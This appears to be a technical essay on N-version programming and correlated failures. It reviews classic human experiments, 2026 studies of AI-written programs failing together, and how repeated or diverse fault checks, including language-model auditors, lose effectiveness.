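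Another shared fault caused failures that overlapped much more. Some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by examining the angle formed at one of them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot one of the two. The fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version also failed on all 37 of those cases.

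*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to faults in the code. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. Other programmers had made different errors, some in entirely unrelated parts of the programs, but certain special inputs caused difficulty in several parts of the solution and so triggered these errors together. The 1985 model predicts this second kind of overlap even when programmers share no misconception. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would have done little to reduce it.

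Pairing versions from different universities did not help much either. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times, including on all 323 cases where version 8 failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would have been expected to fail together about 0.3 times. A 1-out-of-2 system built from them would have been no more reliable than version 8 alone. But the overlap varied widely between pairs. Of the 90 pairs with one version from each university in which both versions failed at least once, 54 never failed together.

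### What a vote among three was worth

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, averaged the failure rates of all the three-version votes that could be formed from the 27 programs. The average vote failed on 37 cases in a million, compared with 698 for the average single version, so voting made failures 19 times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, the average vote would have failed on about one case in a million.

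Much of this gain came from outvoting a single bad program. Version 22, the worst, accounted for half of all the failures, and without it the gain drops from 19 to 11. The median version failed only 97 times, so the average vote was less than three times as reliable as a typical program. Eight of the 27 versions were more reliable than the average vote. Some votes were also less reliable than one of their own members. A vote among versions 3, 8 and 20 would have failed at least 325 times, while version 8 alone failed 323 times.

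A manager choosing one version in advance could not have known which eight to prefer. Version 22 passed a 200-case acceptance test that it had about a 14% chance of passing. Voting protected against such bad luck, but a few thousand more test cases would almost certainly have caught version 22 as well.

### The critics

Algirdas Avizienis had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen. He and three of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested the method properly. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

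Avizienis blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". Knight and Leveson pointed out that his own group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had also used students, and doubted that paying them and having them work in the summer would prevent similar mistakes. One participant in Knight and Leveson's experiment had more than ten years of professional experience, yet wrote a program whose failures were correlated with those of a program by a student who had none. This is only one case, and better evidence comes from an experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, in which professional programmers built a system to commercial standards. A second version took over whenever a check rejected the first version's output, which prevented about 70% of failures. The gain was useful but modest, although the check may have been responsible for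 some of the remaining failures.

The critics also said that the acceptance test was far too small and that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their programs, and that the 200 acceptance cases served only to keep unsuitable programs out of the experiment. The students' programs failed on 0.07% of cases, compared with 27% for those in one of the UCLA experiments, though the UCLA cases may have been chosen for their difficulty.

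More testing would have weakened the result only if it removed shared faults at least as readily as other faults, and there is some evidence that it doesn't. In a study of eight versions, Shimeall and Leveson found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggest that people who write tests may overlook the same things as people who write programs. The UCLA experiment that the critics cited most often shows a similar pattern. Its teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, including only one identical pair. Later testing found five more faults, again including one identical pair. The numbers are small, but shared faults made up a much larger proportion of the faults that survived.

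The UCLA researchers counted identical faults rather than coincident failures, and they did not test for statistical independence. The critics took this single pair among 82 faults as proof that good practice could produce independence, but different faults can also make programs fail together.

Critics also objected that the task was too small. Its specification filled six pages and could be met in 327 lines of code, while the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and needed at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both were small by industrial standards, and that the UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the teams less room to differ. They had said from the start that their result applied to one application and might not extend to others. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that separate development guarantees independent failures,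 but engineers can't use it to predict how large the dependence will be in a different system.

Studies of commercial products give mixed answers to that question. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) describes two. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave the same data to nine commercial packages for processing seismic measurements and found that the results disagreed in the first or second decimal place. Software errors caused these disagreements, which were not randomly distributed. Ilir Gashi collected bug reports for four database products and found very few bugs that affected more than one product, and none that caused failures in more than two.

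### The NASA experiment

NASA sponsored a larger experiment, which Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (1991). Sixty programmers at four universities produced 20 versions of an inertial guidance program, and the researchers tested each version on about 900,000 inputs. The group included John Kelly, one of Knight and Leveson's critics. According to Knight and Leveson, the group concluded, as they had, that the versions did not fail independently.

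The researchers simulated sensor failures, so the versions ran in six conditions. The measured figures in the following table come from Littlewood and colleagues. The last column gives the value for three independent versions, 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where p is the average failure probability.

| Failures per million, one version | Failures per million, vote of three | Gain from voting | Vote of three if independent |
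|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 0.004 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 0.016 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 0.021 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 0.67 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 122 |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 2,462 |

In the four conditions where single versions were most reliable, votes failed between 200 and 4,000 times as often as the formula predicts. In the other two, they failed about as often as predicted, but this doesn't prove that those failures were independent, because the formula treats all 20 versions as equally reliable. If a few bad versions caused most of the failures, votes among versions that failed independently would have failed less often than the formula predicts.

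Gains as small as a factor of two to five imply that some demands make many versions fail. If all the troublesome demands in the first row were equally difficult, each would make about 18% of versions fail. The same calculation for Knight and Leveson's programs gives 1.8%. Two populations of fairly reliable programs can therefore have difficulty functions with very different peaks, and voting improved reliability much more for Knight and Leveson's programs.

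### Thousands of programs for one problem

With 20 or 27 versions, an experimenter can't distinguish a demand on which 1% of programs fail from one on which none do. Van der Meulen avoided this problem by using the Online Judge, a website run from the University of Valladolid, where anyone can submit a program for any of about 1,500 short problems. The site tests each program automatically and tells its author whether it is correct. By May 2004 it had received more than 2.5 million submissions from all over the world, apparently mostly from university students.

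Van der Meulen analysed more than sixty problems, each with at least 1,000 submissions and a unique correct output for every input. For most of them he ran the programs on 2,500 or 10,000 demands. He used only each author's first submission, since people who resubmit tend to repeat their own faults. He also excluded programs that failed on every demand.

One problem uses the sequence made by repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. The program must find the longest such sequence for any starting number in a given range. Of 13,575 authors, 5,506 solved it at the first attempt. The other 8,069 programs had 1,012 different failure sets, but only a few of these were common, and a few bugs largely determined the shape of the difficulty function. The demands in a failure set were often scattered, so testers can't assume that a program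 that works on two similar inputs will work on those in between.

Van der Meulen gradually removed the least reliable programs from each population to see how the benefit of a second version changes as programs improve. At each step he calculated how much less often a 1-out-of-2 pair failed than a single version. Failures were close to independent among unreliable programs and increasingly correlated among reliable ones, where a pair failed on average about 100 times less often than a single version. Knight and Leveson's programs, written by a very different group of programmers, give a broadly similar factor of 54.

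Unreliable programs fail nearly independently partly because the ratio of actual joint failures to the number expected under independence can't exceed 1/p, where p is each program's probability of failure on a demand. That limit is only two for programs that fail half of the time, but 10,000 for programs that fail once in 10,000 demands.

Programmers remove the obvious and idiosyncratic mistakes, but a few common ones survive even in the better programs. Van der Meulen found that the difficulty function changed shape as programmers corrected and resubmitted their programs for the sequence problem. The correlation among reliable programs is what one would expect if correction makes most demands safe but leaves a few on which programs are still relatively likely to fail.

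Pairs of programs written in different languages (C, C++ or Pascal) were only slightly more reliable than pairs written in the same language. The languages differed most clearly in loops that count from one number to another, where Pascal programmers made almost no mistakes but C and C++ programmers made many kinds.

The Online Judge programs are tiny, and van der Meulen had no control over who wrote them or how. Online Judge users could also submit a careless first attempt without penalty, whereas the programs by Knight and Leveson's students had to pass an acceptance test. The study is therefore better evidence about how θ changes as programs improve than about how much a flight control system would gain from having two versions.

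### Three ordinary versions or one good one

Les Hatton argued in 1997 that a developer would do better to spend money on three versions of ordinary quality than on a single excellent one, even though the versions would not fail independently. He judged that voting among the three would improve reliability by more than the gap between ordinary and state-of-the-art software. He also expected this advantage to grow as software improved.

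Littlewood and colleagues checked that last prediction against both sets of experimental data. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's versions one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly, reaching 47 after nine and 92 after fifteen. This broadly supports Hatton, although by that point voting failed so rarely that the gain was calculated from a handful of test cases. The NASA data show the reverse, with gains of two to five where single versions were most reliable and 64 and 12 where they were least so. Littlewood and colleagues admit that neither experiment was designed to answer the question. They concluded that dependence can rise or fall as versions improve, and that nobody can say in advance which will happen.

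The comparison also depends on what the same money would achieve if spent on one version. Pike (2009), in *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time*, accepts that several versions improve reliability, but says the improvement is too small to make them cost-effective compared with other ways of tolerating faults. Littlewood and colleagues, however, note that testing has sharply diminishing returns. As a program improves, its remaining faults become harder to find, and removing each one helps less. Making one version as reliable as a pair could therefore cost more than writing the second version. The experiments by Knight and Leveson, NASA and van der Meulen can support Hatton's argument only in part. They show that voting often improves reliability considerably, but they did not measure these costs, so they don't show whether spending the same money on one version would have improved it as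 much.

Researchers were still divided in 2005, when *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk) described reliability and the correlation of faults as debatable. Michael Lyu had been one of the critics of the 1986 experiment.

### Airbus and Boeing

Aircraft manufacturers had to decide whether to use diverse software before there was agreement about its value. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the certification of the Airbus A320, A330 and A340 did not depend on their diverse software. Airbus treated diversity as a source of extra confidence in aircraft that relied on software more than any earlier airliner. Boeing rejected diverse software for the 777 so that its engineers could talk to each other, but both companies used different types of processor in their redundant computers.

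The civil aviation guidelines of the time let a manufacturer offer diversity in place of some other safety measures, but only if it demonstrated the specific benefit it claimed. The experiments suggest that this would be hard, since the gain from voting ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 64 within the NASA study alone.

Service records have not shown which company was right. When Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2001, nobody had reported a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in a system with diverse versions. Versions had sometimes disagreed in service, which may mean that one was wrong and the other prevented a failure. But a brief hardware fault or a small difference between two correct answers can also cause a disagreement. Manufacturers said they had found some software faults, none of them dangerous.

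Knight and Leveson also cite a report that developers had found shared faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe. This count does not measure how often the faults would have caused failures, or how many other faults the second version caught.

Comparing the two companies' safety records would not help much either, because their aircraft differ in many other ways and catastrophic software failures are too rare for a useful comparison. One study of American aviation records tentatively estimated that avionics software failed between once in a million and once in 100 million hours, even in systems whose failures had been serious enough to prompt official safety directives. Littlewood and colleagues nevertheless consider diversity a reasonable choice, even for a system that later proves to have had no design faults. Software quality varies widely, and a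 second version is insurance against the first being unusually bad, as version 22 was in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

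## Experiments with programs written by AI

Two groups of researchers found in 2026 that programs written by AI fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent. Neither group showed that the AI models' shared training was the cause, because Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such failures whenever some demands are harder than others, whoever or whatever writes the programs.

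### The launch interceptor task again

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined five agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode) with various language models, and had each of 23 combinations write the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 12 produced no program to test, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer in the acceptance test of 200 cases. The other 48 programs passed.

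The researchers ran these 48 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. Twenty-seven versions never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. The versions failed 387 times on average, compared with about 700 for the students' programs in 1986. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also had much lower failure rates than the 1986 one, so the students' inexperience may explain the difference.

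Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs. If the versions had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 115, and the observed number is 29.2 standard deviations above that. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures depends heavily on how many versions are compared, so the AI programs' ratio of 3.7 does not show that they are less dependent than the students' programs, whose ratio was about ten. Among the 13 Pascal programs alone, the ratio was 155, although the same 419 inputs account for nearly all the joint failures both in that group and in the full set. Adding versions can lower the ratio because it increases the expected number of joint failures, while an input on which two versions already fail counts only once, even if sixteen more fail on it.

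### One mistake in eighteen programs

Most of the joint failures came from a geometry mistake in two of the program's 15 conditions, both of which involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the AI programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which can be far smaller. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0), the circumcircle has a radius of 5.05, but the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 1. A program with this mistake would wrongly output that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 3.

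Ron and colleagues traced other failures to an ambiguity about angles. A program can compare the angle at a point with a threshold, or subtract the angle from a full turn and compare the result with a matching threshold. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification requires programs to treat nearly equal numbers as equal, so the methods give different results in borderline cases. The researchers conclude that joint failures can reveal weaknesses in a specification. Ambiguity explains the angle failures better than the circle failures, since whether three points fit inside a circle is not ambiguous.

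Ron and colleagues don't estimate the difficulty function, θ, but their published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct it. The following figures are new calculations from those counts, not results they reported. Sixteen versions failed on exactly the same 419 inputs, and two more, including the worst version, failed on those inputs and others.

| Inputs, out of a million | Versions that failed, out of 48 | Estimated difficulty, θ |
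|---|---|---|
| 419 | 18 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.042 |
| 11,035 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 988,536 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers' results for majority votes provide a check. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and found an average of 130.99 failures per group. According to the reconstruction, a group fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18. The number of such groups is

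C(18, 2) × 30 + C(18, 3) = 4,590 + 816 = 5,406

and their failures, averaged over all groups, come to 5,406 × 419 / 17,296 = 130.96. The ten inputs on which two other versions failed together add 0.03, which gives the published average. The reconstruction also leaves 11,844 groups that never fail, exactly the published number.

When one AI version failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 15% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the students' programs. Voting among three versions therefore reduced failures less for the AI programs, by a factor of about 3 compared with 19 for the students' programs. Individual AI programs failed less often than the students' programs, but a vote among three of them failed more often, 131 times in a million compared with 37, though the two experiments used different random inputs.

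Even the AI programs' modest gain came largely from outvoting one bad version. Without that version, a single version would have failed 173 times on average, and a vote among three would have failed 123 times.

Using different languages made no useful difference. Both versions failed on the 419 inputs in 14% of pairs written in different languages and 13% of pairs written in the same language. Using different agents helped somewhat. Both versions failed on those inputs in about 20% of pairs from the same agent and 12% of pairs from different agents. None of the 11 versions that Codex wrote failed on any input.

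### Would a larger vote help?

A difficulty of 0.375 is below one half, so Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts that larger votes will fail on fewer of these 419 inputs. Ron and colleagues published voting results only for groups of three, but the reconstruction shows what larger groups drawn from their 48 versions would have done:

| Versions voting | Share of the 419 inputs that fail, by the model with θ = 0.375 | Share that fail, on average, for groups drawn from the 48 versions |
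|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 27.5% | 26.6% |
| 9 | 21.7% | 19.4% |
| 21 | 11.9% | 5.7% |

The last column falls faster because only 18 of the 48 versions contain the mistake, and those 18 can never form a majority in a group of 37 or more. If the supply of new versions were unlimited, the model's figures would apply, and a group would need more than 80 versions to bring the share below 1%.

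This improvement is far from certain, because the estimate of θ is rough. If the 48 versions were independent draws from one population, θ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.52. The real uncertainty is greater, since each combination of agent and model wrote up to three of the versions. For a manager who didn't use Codex, θ would be about 18/37, or 0.49, and a vote among 21 versions would still fail on about 45% of these inputs.

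Comparing the versions during testing would be more useful. A version with the circle mistake and one without it give different results on about one input in 2,400, so about 11,000 random inputs would expose the mistake with 99% probability. Five versions chosen at random from the 48 include both kinds 91% of the time. The acceptance test of 200 cases had only an 8% chance of catching a version that failed on the 419 inputs.

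### Twelve models and 224 problems

The circle mistake comes from one specification, so it can't show how often AI programs fail together on other tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 224 short problems from programming contests. They asked for five programs per problem in each of five programming languages with each of three prompts: a plain request, an instruction to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. They did not test the largest models of the time.

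The researchers chose problems that were neither too easy nor too hard for earlier AI programs, and discarded any new program that failed one of three basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected if each program's failures were spread randomly over the tests. The overlap was significantly larger than expected for 66% of pairs on ordinary tests and 72% on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size.

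Voting helped only a little. The average probability of passing every test rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for a vote among three and 0.91 for a vote among five. Nogueira and colleagues divided these gains by the gains that independent failures would have produced. The results were 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five, which implies that five independent programs would have reached roughly 0.95. They also compared groups that had something in common with mixed groups:

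| What the programs in a group share or vary | Three programs, same | Three programs, mixed | Five programs, same | Five programs, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The choice of model mattered most, and asking for unconventional solutions made little difference. In groups of three, each of the 12 models gained more from voting with programs by other models than with more of its own. But no combination was more reliable than the best model alone. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while single programs by GPT-OSS reached 0.98.

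Nogueira and colleagues also inspected about 650 faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failure, although most had the same mistake. They used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, without taking into account how its values were arranged. In 1986, four students had likewise made the same error with cosines, but their programs did not often fail together. In other cases, programs with the same mistake also failed on the same inputs. Many programs for one problem used a slow loop where a short formula would have worked, and they all ran out of time on the same large inputs.

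Voting on outputs requires running every program. One way to avoid this is to choose the program whose code most resembles the others. *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair* (2025) reports that this method did worse than a simple baseline on every benchmark tested, because models often made the same mistakes. On Defects4J, a benchmark of software repairs, choosing the program least like the others found a correct answer for 164 of the 205 problems that at least one model had solved.

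### Shared difficulty and shared origin

Shared difficulty and shared origin can each explain why AI programs fail together. With shared difficulty, some demands are hard for anyone who attempts them. With shared origin, the programs come from the same model, or from models that learned from the same text, and authors with a different background would have handled the demand correctly. The distinction matters to a manager because mixing models can reduce failures with a shared origin but can't make a demand easier for every model.

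Safety engineers raised the second explanation soon after the new experiments began. In *N-version programming moves the goal posts*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Thomas (2026) recalled Knight and Leveson's explanation that people taught in similar ways make similar oversights, and suggested that language models may share this weakness. Another contributor argued that models trained on existing code will have learned its common defects. In reply, Jones (2026) suggested comparing models trained mainly on texts from different cultures, such as Chinese and American models.

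A large z, like the 29.2 that Ron and colleagues found, shows that failures are not independent on a randomly chosen demand. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this whenever some demands are harder than others, so a large z does not support one explanation over the other. It also overstates the strength of the evidence, because the calculation treats the million inputs as separate pieces of evidence, while 419 of the 429 joint failures come from one mistake that 18 programs share. The experiment shows beyond doubt that those programs fail together, but it is much weaker evidence about how often AI programs will share mistakes on another task.

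Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation. Their calculation of the expected overlap separates ordinary tests from edge cases but treats all tests within each group as equally hard. Differences in difficulty within either group would therefore increase the actual overlap, even if the programs' authors had nothing in common.

The difference between votes among programs from one model and votes among programs from several models is better evidence of the effect of shared origin, because both kinds of vote use the same tests. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, each model is a method with its own difficulty function. If every model had the same difficulty function, mixing models would bring no advantage. This evidence concerns programs from the same model, so it doesn't show whether different models fail together because of similar training data.

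### Allowing for difficulty

One remedy is to estimate how hard each demand is and see whether any dependence remains. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, did this for language models answering multiple-choice questions. One of their datasets covered 72 models and 14,042 questions. When they allowed only for each model's overall accuracy, models appeared to agree far more than independent models would. When they also allowed for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

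Shared origin may still matter, because the researchers had to estimate difficulty from the same models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed to have almost no excess correlation, but it reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. The estimates based only on OpenAI's models had measured what was difficult for those models in particular.

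A theorem in the same paper shows that statistics alone can't distinguish shared difficulty from shared origin. For any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden conditions makes the models fail independently given those conditions. The simplest construction makes each hidden condition a complete list of which models fail. Given the list, each model's failure probability is either 0 or 1, so learning that one model has failed adds no information about another. Treating this list as the "difficulty" doesn't explain the failures, because it only restates them. An experimenter must therefore decide in advance what counts as difficulty, and compare authors whose origins really differ.

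### A test that could separate them

An experimenter would first have each model write many programs for the same specification, in separate sessions. Ron and colleagues had only one program for each combination of agent, model and language, so they could not estimate how often a combination would repeat its mistake. With many programs from each model, an experimenter can estimate the difficulty, θ, of each demand separately for each model.

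Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected repeated answers from language models, though the answers were rough numerical estimates and not programs. Fifteen models answered 529 questions about 350 times each. For a given question, separate answers by one model had almost uncorrelated errors after adjustment for differences between runs. Across questions, the correlation between two answers was 0.91 for the same model and 0.59 for different models, so averaging the answers of thirty copies of a model typically reduced the error by less than 2%. These results closely match Eckhardt and Lee's account, in which failures are independent for a known demand but not for an unknown one.

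Some runs in this experiment used a different version of the prompt. Before the researchers allowed for differences between runs, errors in answers from the same run correlated by as much as 0.65 for one model, even on a known question. The shared prompt is a common influence of the kind Salako and Strigini described. Experimenters therefore have to either use the same prompt throughout or vary it separately for each program.

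The second step would be to compare pairs of programs from the same model with pairs from different models on each demand. Suppose that half of all AI programs fail on a demand. If half of each model's programs fail, any two programs both fail with probability 0.25. If instead half of the models always write programs that fail and the rest never do, two programs from the same model both fail with probability 0.5, while two from different models, chosen at random from a large number, still both fail with probability 0.25. The average difficulty is the same in both cases, so the gap between 0.5 and 0.25 is due to which model wrote the programs.

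Two studies extend the comparison to related models. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports correlations that remained after allowing for question difficulty. Of 276 pairs of models, the two with the highest correlations were a pair from the Phi family and a pair from the Llama family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a subtler kind of relationship among 38 models. They judged how similarly two models wrote by how well a compression program could shorten their texts together. On all ten benchmarks, models that wrote more alike tended to share more wrong answers, even among pairs of similar accuracy, though the relationship was modest, with an average correlation of about 0.2 in size. Difficulty common to every model can't easily explain this relationship, since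 all the pairs answered the same questions.

Programs written by people would provide a more distant comparison. The mistake would look like an ordinary difficulty of the task if people given the launch interceptor specification also used the circumcircle in 37.5% of their programs, and like a weakness of the models if hardly any did. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research on test generation that found such a contrast, with errors tightly clustered in AI-generated checking programs and widely scattered in human work. But if people and models made the mistake equally often, the result would be hard to interpret, because models learn from code that people wrote and may have picked up the mistake from it.

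Only an experiment that changes the training data could settle that point. Researchers could train several small models on separate collections of code and several others on a shared collection, and keep everything else the same. If programs from the second group failed together more often, with similar average failure rates, the shared data would be responsible. The effect of the specification needs a similar experiment. Shape of Code notes that people often blame joint failures on the use of one specification for every version, but reports no known published study that has tested this.

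## From programs that vote to checks that look for faults

Running the same check twice removes fewer faults than we would expect from squaring its miss rate, because the faults missed the first time are mostly ones that the check is bad at finding. Eckhardt and Lee's formula gives this result if we substitute faults for demands and checks for program versions. Adding a different kind of check often works better than repeating the same one. But if any one check can block the work, each added check also causes more false alarms.

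### Faults in place of demands

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied the model to methods of finding faults in a single program. They imagine a numbered list of every fault that the program might contain. Some faults are more common than others, so each has its own probability of being the one that a random choice picks out. These probabilities replace the demand profile, and the difficulty function becomes

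θ(i) = the probability that one application of a check misses fault i

One application of a check might be a reviewer reading the code, a language model examining it once, or a set of 1,000 random test cases. The outcome is uncertain because another reviewer, another run of the model or another set of tests might have found a fault that this one missed.

The average, E[θ], is the probability that the check misses a randomly chosen fault. Littlewood and colleagues call this the check's ineffectiveness, and define its effectiveness as 1 − E[θ]. If programs contain 20 faults on average and a check's ineffectiveness is 0.18, an average of 3.6 faults remain after the check.

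Now suppose that two reviewers apply the same method without seeing each other's findings, so that their misses are independent for any given fault. For a randomly chosen fault, the 1985 formula then gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if every fault is equally hard to find, and Littlewood and colleagues are certain that no real method finds all faults equally hard to detect.

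Finding many faults may do little for reliability, so they also define a measure that weights each fault by the share of failures it causes. Suppose nine faults each cause 1% of a program's failures and a tenth causes 91%. A check that always finds the nine and never the tenth is 90% effective by count but prevents only 9% of failures. Both measures use the same formulas, with different weights in the averages.

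### What the first check leaves behind

Suppose that a check has a 0.1 probability of missing each of the easier faults, which make up 90% of the total, and a 0.9 probability of missing each of the rest. Then

- One check misses: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Two checks both miss: 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09

Squaring 0.18 gives 0.032, about a third of the true figure. The gap widens quickly with more repetitions:

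| Checks | Faults that survive | Faults that would survive if misses were independent | Hard faults among the survivors | Survivors that the next check misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 9% | 3.2% | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 7.4% | 0.58% | 99% | 89% |
| 5 | 5.9% | 0.019% | more than 99.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 3.5% | 0.0000036% | more than 99.9% | 90% |

After ten checks, about one fault in 29 remains. If the checks missed faults independently, about four in 100 million would remain. Every check in the table is equally good, but the later ones work on a harder set of faults. Hard faults are a tenth of the total at first, half of those that survive one check and nine-tenths of those that survive two.

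Language models show the same diminishing returns. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had one model look for faults in 110 short programs written by another company's model. The auditor blocked 10.7% of them on a single reading and 30.0% on at least one of eight readings. If the readings had been independent, eight would have caught about 60%. The programs had passed a set of visible tests before failing hidden ones, so the easiest faults were already gone.

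*GUITAR-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI agents that look for planted defects by operating a program's graphical interface. One run with a DeepSeek model found 21% of the defects, and four runs together found 36%. Four independent runs would have found 61%. The second run added 8.2 percentage points and the fourth added only 2.1.

Bugs that one model misses tend to be hard for other models to find too. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna search 20 software projects nine times for bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Other models found 87% of the bugs that all nine runs had found, but only 5% of those that all nine had missed.

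If a check always gives the same verdict on the same work, θ is either 0 or 1 for every fault. Then θ² equals θ, and repeating the check finds no more faults. Dong came close to this case with another auditor, a model run with its sampling randomness turned off. Seven more readings raised its detection rate by only 1.8 points, though the design could not separate the effect of that setting from the effect of changing the model.

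### A different kind of check

By the 1989 formula, the probability that two different methods, A and B, both miss a fault is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance of their difficulties. Suppose B also misses 18% of faults overall, but only 10% of those that are hard for A and 19% of the others. Applying each method once then leaves 2.6% of faults, fewer than remain after ten applications of A.

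Pairs of programs rarely have negative covariance, partly because most demands are easy for every program. Averages over faults don't include a similar mass of easy cases, so negative covariance is more plausible for checks. Littlewood and colleagues found it in data from an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. The experimenters planted eight faults in each of two programs. Twenty-seven students looked for the faults by reading the code, and 36 others by testing what the programs did. In one case, 15% of the readers and 94% of the testers missed the fault. In another, 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed it.

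| Faults that remain after | Program 1 | Program 2 | Both programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 41.2% | 44.0% | 42.6% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% | 48.3% |
| Two readers | 23.5% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| A reader and a tester | 19.9% | 17.9% | 18.9% |
| A reader and a tester, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% | 20.6% |

On both programs, a reader and a tester together left fewer faults than two readers, although individual readers did better than individual testers. On the second program, the reader and tester also left fewer faults than expected if each missed faults independently. The result probably overstates the benefit of combining the two methods, because the experimenters chose faults that people had found during fieldwork and that either method could in principle detect. This excluded any fault that both methods always miss.

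Experimenters can measure θ much more easily for faults than for demands, because they can give one program with known faults to dozens of people. But a real project has its own faults, and nobody has measured θ for them. Littlewood and colleagues therefore suggest grouping faults into classes and measuring miss rates for each class. In the signalling programs, faults in the labels for train routes formed one class. Readers missed 70% of these and testers missed 29%, while for all other faults the rates were 33% and 55%. Littlewood and colleagues used only these four rates and the share of faults in each class to calculate that a reader and a tester would both miss 18.8% of faults, very close to the 18.9% in the table.

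Class averages are less reliable when the same method is used twice, because they hide differences in difficulty within each class. They give 20.7% for two readers, when the true figure was 24.4%. This affects one of the paper's conclusions. In the paper's calculation for a new program with equal numbers of faults in the two classes, two testers would miss 19.2% of faults and a reader and a tester would miss 19.4%, so testing twice would be slightly better. With the miss rates for individual faults, the figures are 23.4% and 19.5%, so the mixed pair would be clearly better.

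### How to divide the effort

Littlewood and colleagues measure the diversity of two methods by the average squared difference between their difficulties, E[(θA − θB)²]. As with pairs of programs, the mixed pair misses fewer faults than AA and BB do on average, by half this quantity. In the signalling data, AA and BB missed 27.5% of faults on average. The diversity was 0.172, so the mixed pair missed 8.6 percentage points fewer, or 18.9%.

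If all the available methods are equally effective when used twice, the most diverse pair is therefore the best. The earlier rule for spreading several methods evenly over several versions also applies to checks.

To use these rules, a manager needs units of effort that make the methods comparable, such as the number of test cases equivalent to a day of code reading. Littlewood and colleagues propose giving the weaker method more time until the two are equally effective. The results must match when each method is used twice, not once.

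Some work on AI reviewers also advises varying the method. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests language models as reviewers of hardware designs, recommends combining different models rather than asking one model repeatedly. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two models reviewing once each found 57% of errors, compared with 43% for one model reviewing twice. The two models still found fewer errors than independent reviews would have.

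### Chains of checks that must all pass

Many AI systems now generate an answer, check it several times, and return it only if it passes every check. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes one for mathematical olympiad problems, which accepts a proof after the same verifier has passed it five times. According to the paper, if the verifier misses an error, a few more runs would very likely catch it. That is true of an error the verifier misses half the time, but not of one it misses 99% of the time.

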